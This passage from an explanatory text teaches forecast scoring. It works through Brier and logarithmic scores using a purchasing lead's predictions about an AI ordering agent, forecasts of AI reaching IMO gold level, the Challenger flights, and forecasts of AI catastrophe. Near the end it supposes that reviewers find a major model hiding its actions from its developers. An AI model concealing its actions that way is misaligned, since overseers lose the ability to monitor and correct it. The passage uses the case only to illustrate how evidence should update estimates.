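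The early mistakes all show too much confidence that a dramatic event would happen soon. They don't all show pessimism about hard problems, since someone who expects to build a superhuman AI by 2010 has greatly underestimated the difficulty. This overconfidence is a reason to move his more extreme estimates toward the middle, as the lead would for any noisy estimate, but it doesn't answer his arguments about why AI might be dangerous. Both sides chose which statements to count after seeing what happened, so neither can settle how good his record is.

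### Scoring predictions

People can avoid that dispute by writing down predictions with probabilities and dates beforehand. The Brier score measures how good such predictions were. For each prediction, it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose the purchasing lead writes down five predictions before the next trials and the first stage of the launch.

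| Prediction | Probability | Happened? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 990 of the next 1,000 trial orders have the right quantity | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| The agent rejects all 50 of an outsider's forged invoices | 80% | No | 0.64 |
| Employees overrule fewer than 2% of its orders in the first month | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| The agent's maker replaces the model within six months | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
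| The connection to the bank works without interruption for a month | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |

Her average is 0.9025/5 = 0.18. This is better than 0.25, but a colleague who had given every prediction 80% would have scored 0.16. Five predictions are too few to rank the two of them. The forged invoices account for most of her score, and she can learn more from them than from the average, because they show where she trusted the agent too much.

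The lead can't expect to improve her score by exaggerating. If she believes an event has probability p but reports q, her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on what she reports, and it is zero only when she reports what she believes. If she believes 71% but tells the board 95%, her expected score worsens from 0.21 to 0.26.

Forecasts of AI progress show how little one question can settle. In early 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in its tournament the same question. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

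| Forecaster | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | At least 16% | At most 0.71 |
| Experts in the tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2.3% | 0.95 |

Yudkowsky came closest, although everyone thought the event unlikely. The superforecasters' low estimate is a reason to trust them less about the speed of AI progress. It is a much weaker reason to distrust them about whether a fast-improving AI will turn against people, because someone can expect rapid progress and still think developers will keep AI under control.

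### Rare events and the final outcome

The Brier score is poor at distinguishing small probabilities. Over the 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last launch, the managers would have scored almost exactly 0 and the engineers 0.0001, so the managers would have looked slightly better. Even over all 135 flights, the scores are nearly tied, at 0.0148 for the managers and 0.0146 for the engineers.

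A logarithmic score clearly separates the engineers from the managers. It adds up the natural logarithms of the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what actually happened, and higher is better. The engineers score −10.5 over the 135 flights and the managers −23.0, because giving something a 1 in 100,000 chance lowers the score by 11.5 each time it happens. The purchasing lead should use this score for serious incidents, and the Brier score for everyday predictions, where a single surprise shouldn't decide the result.

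Scoring doesn't help much when there is only one final outcome. Suppose one forecaster gives AI a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and another gives it 50%. If no catastrophe happens, that result was only 1.9 times as probable under the first estimate as under the second. If one does happen, nobody may survive to score the forecasts. The forecasters' records on near-term events would help to decide between them only if they disagreed about those events for the same reasons they disagree about catastrophe.

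They could look for such events together. Suppose the pessimist gives a 60% chance that outside reviewers will find the next major model hiding its actions from its developers, and the optimist gives 30%. If the reviewers do find this, someone who had trusted both equally should give the pessimist's view a probability of 67% and raise her estimate of the risk from 27.5% to 35%. The outcome of a prediction they agreed on, such as next year's score on a mathematics test, wouldn't change her estimate.
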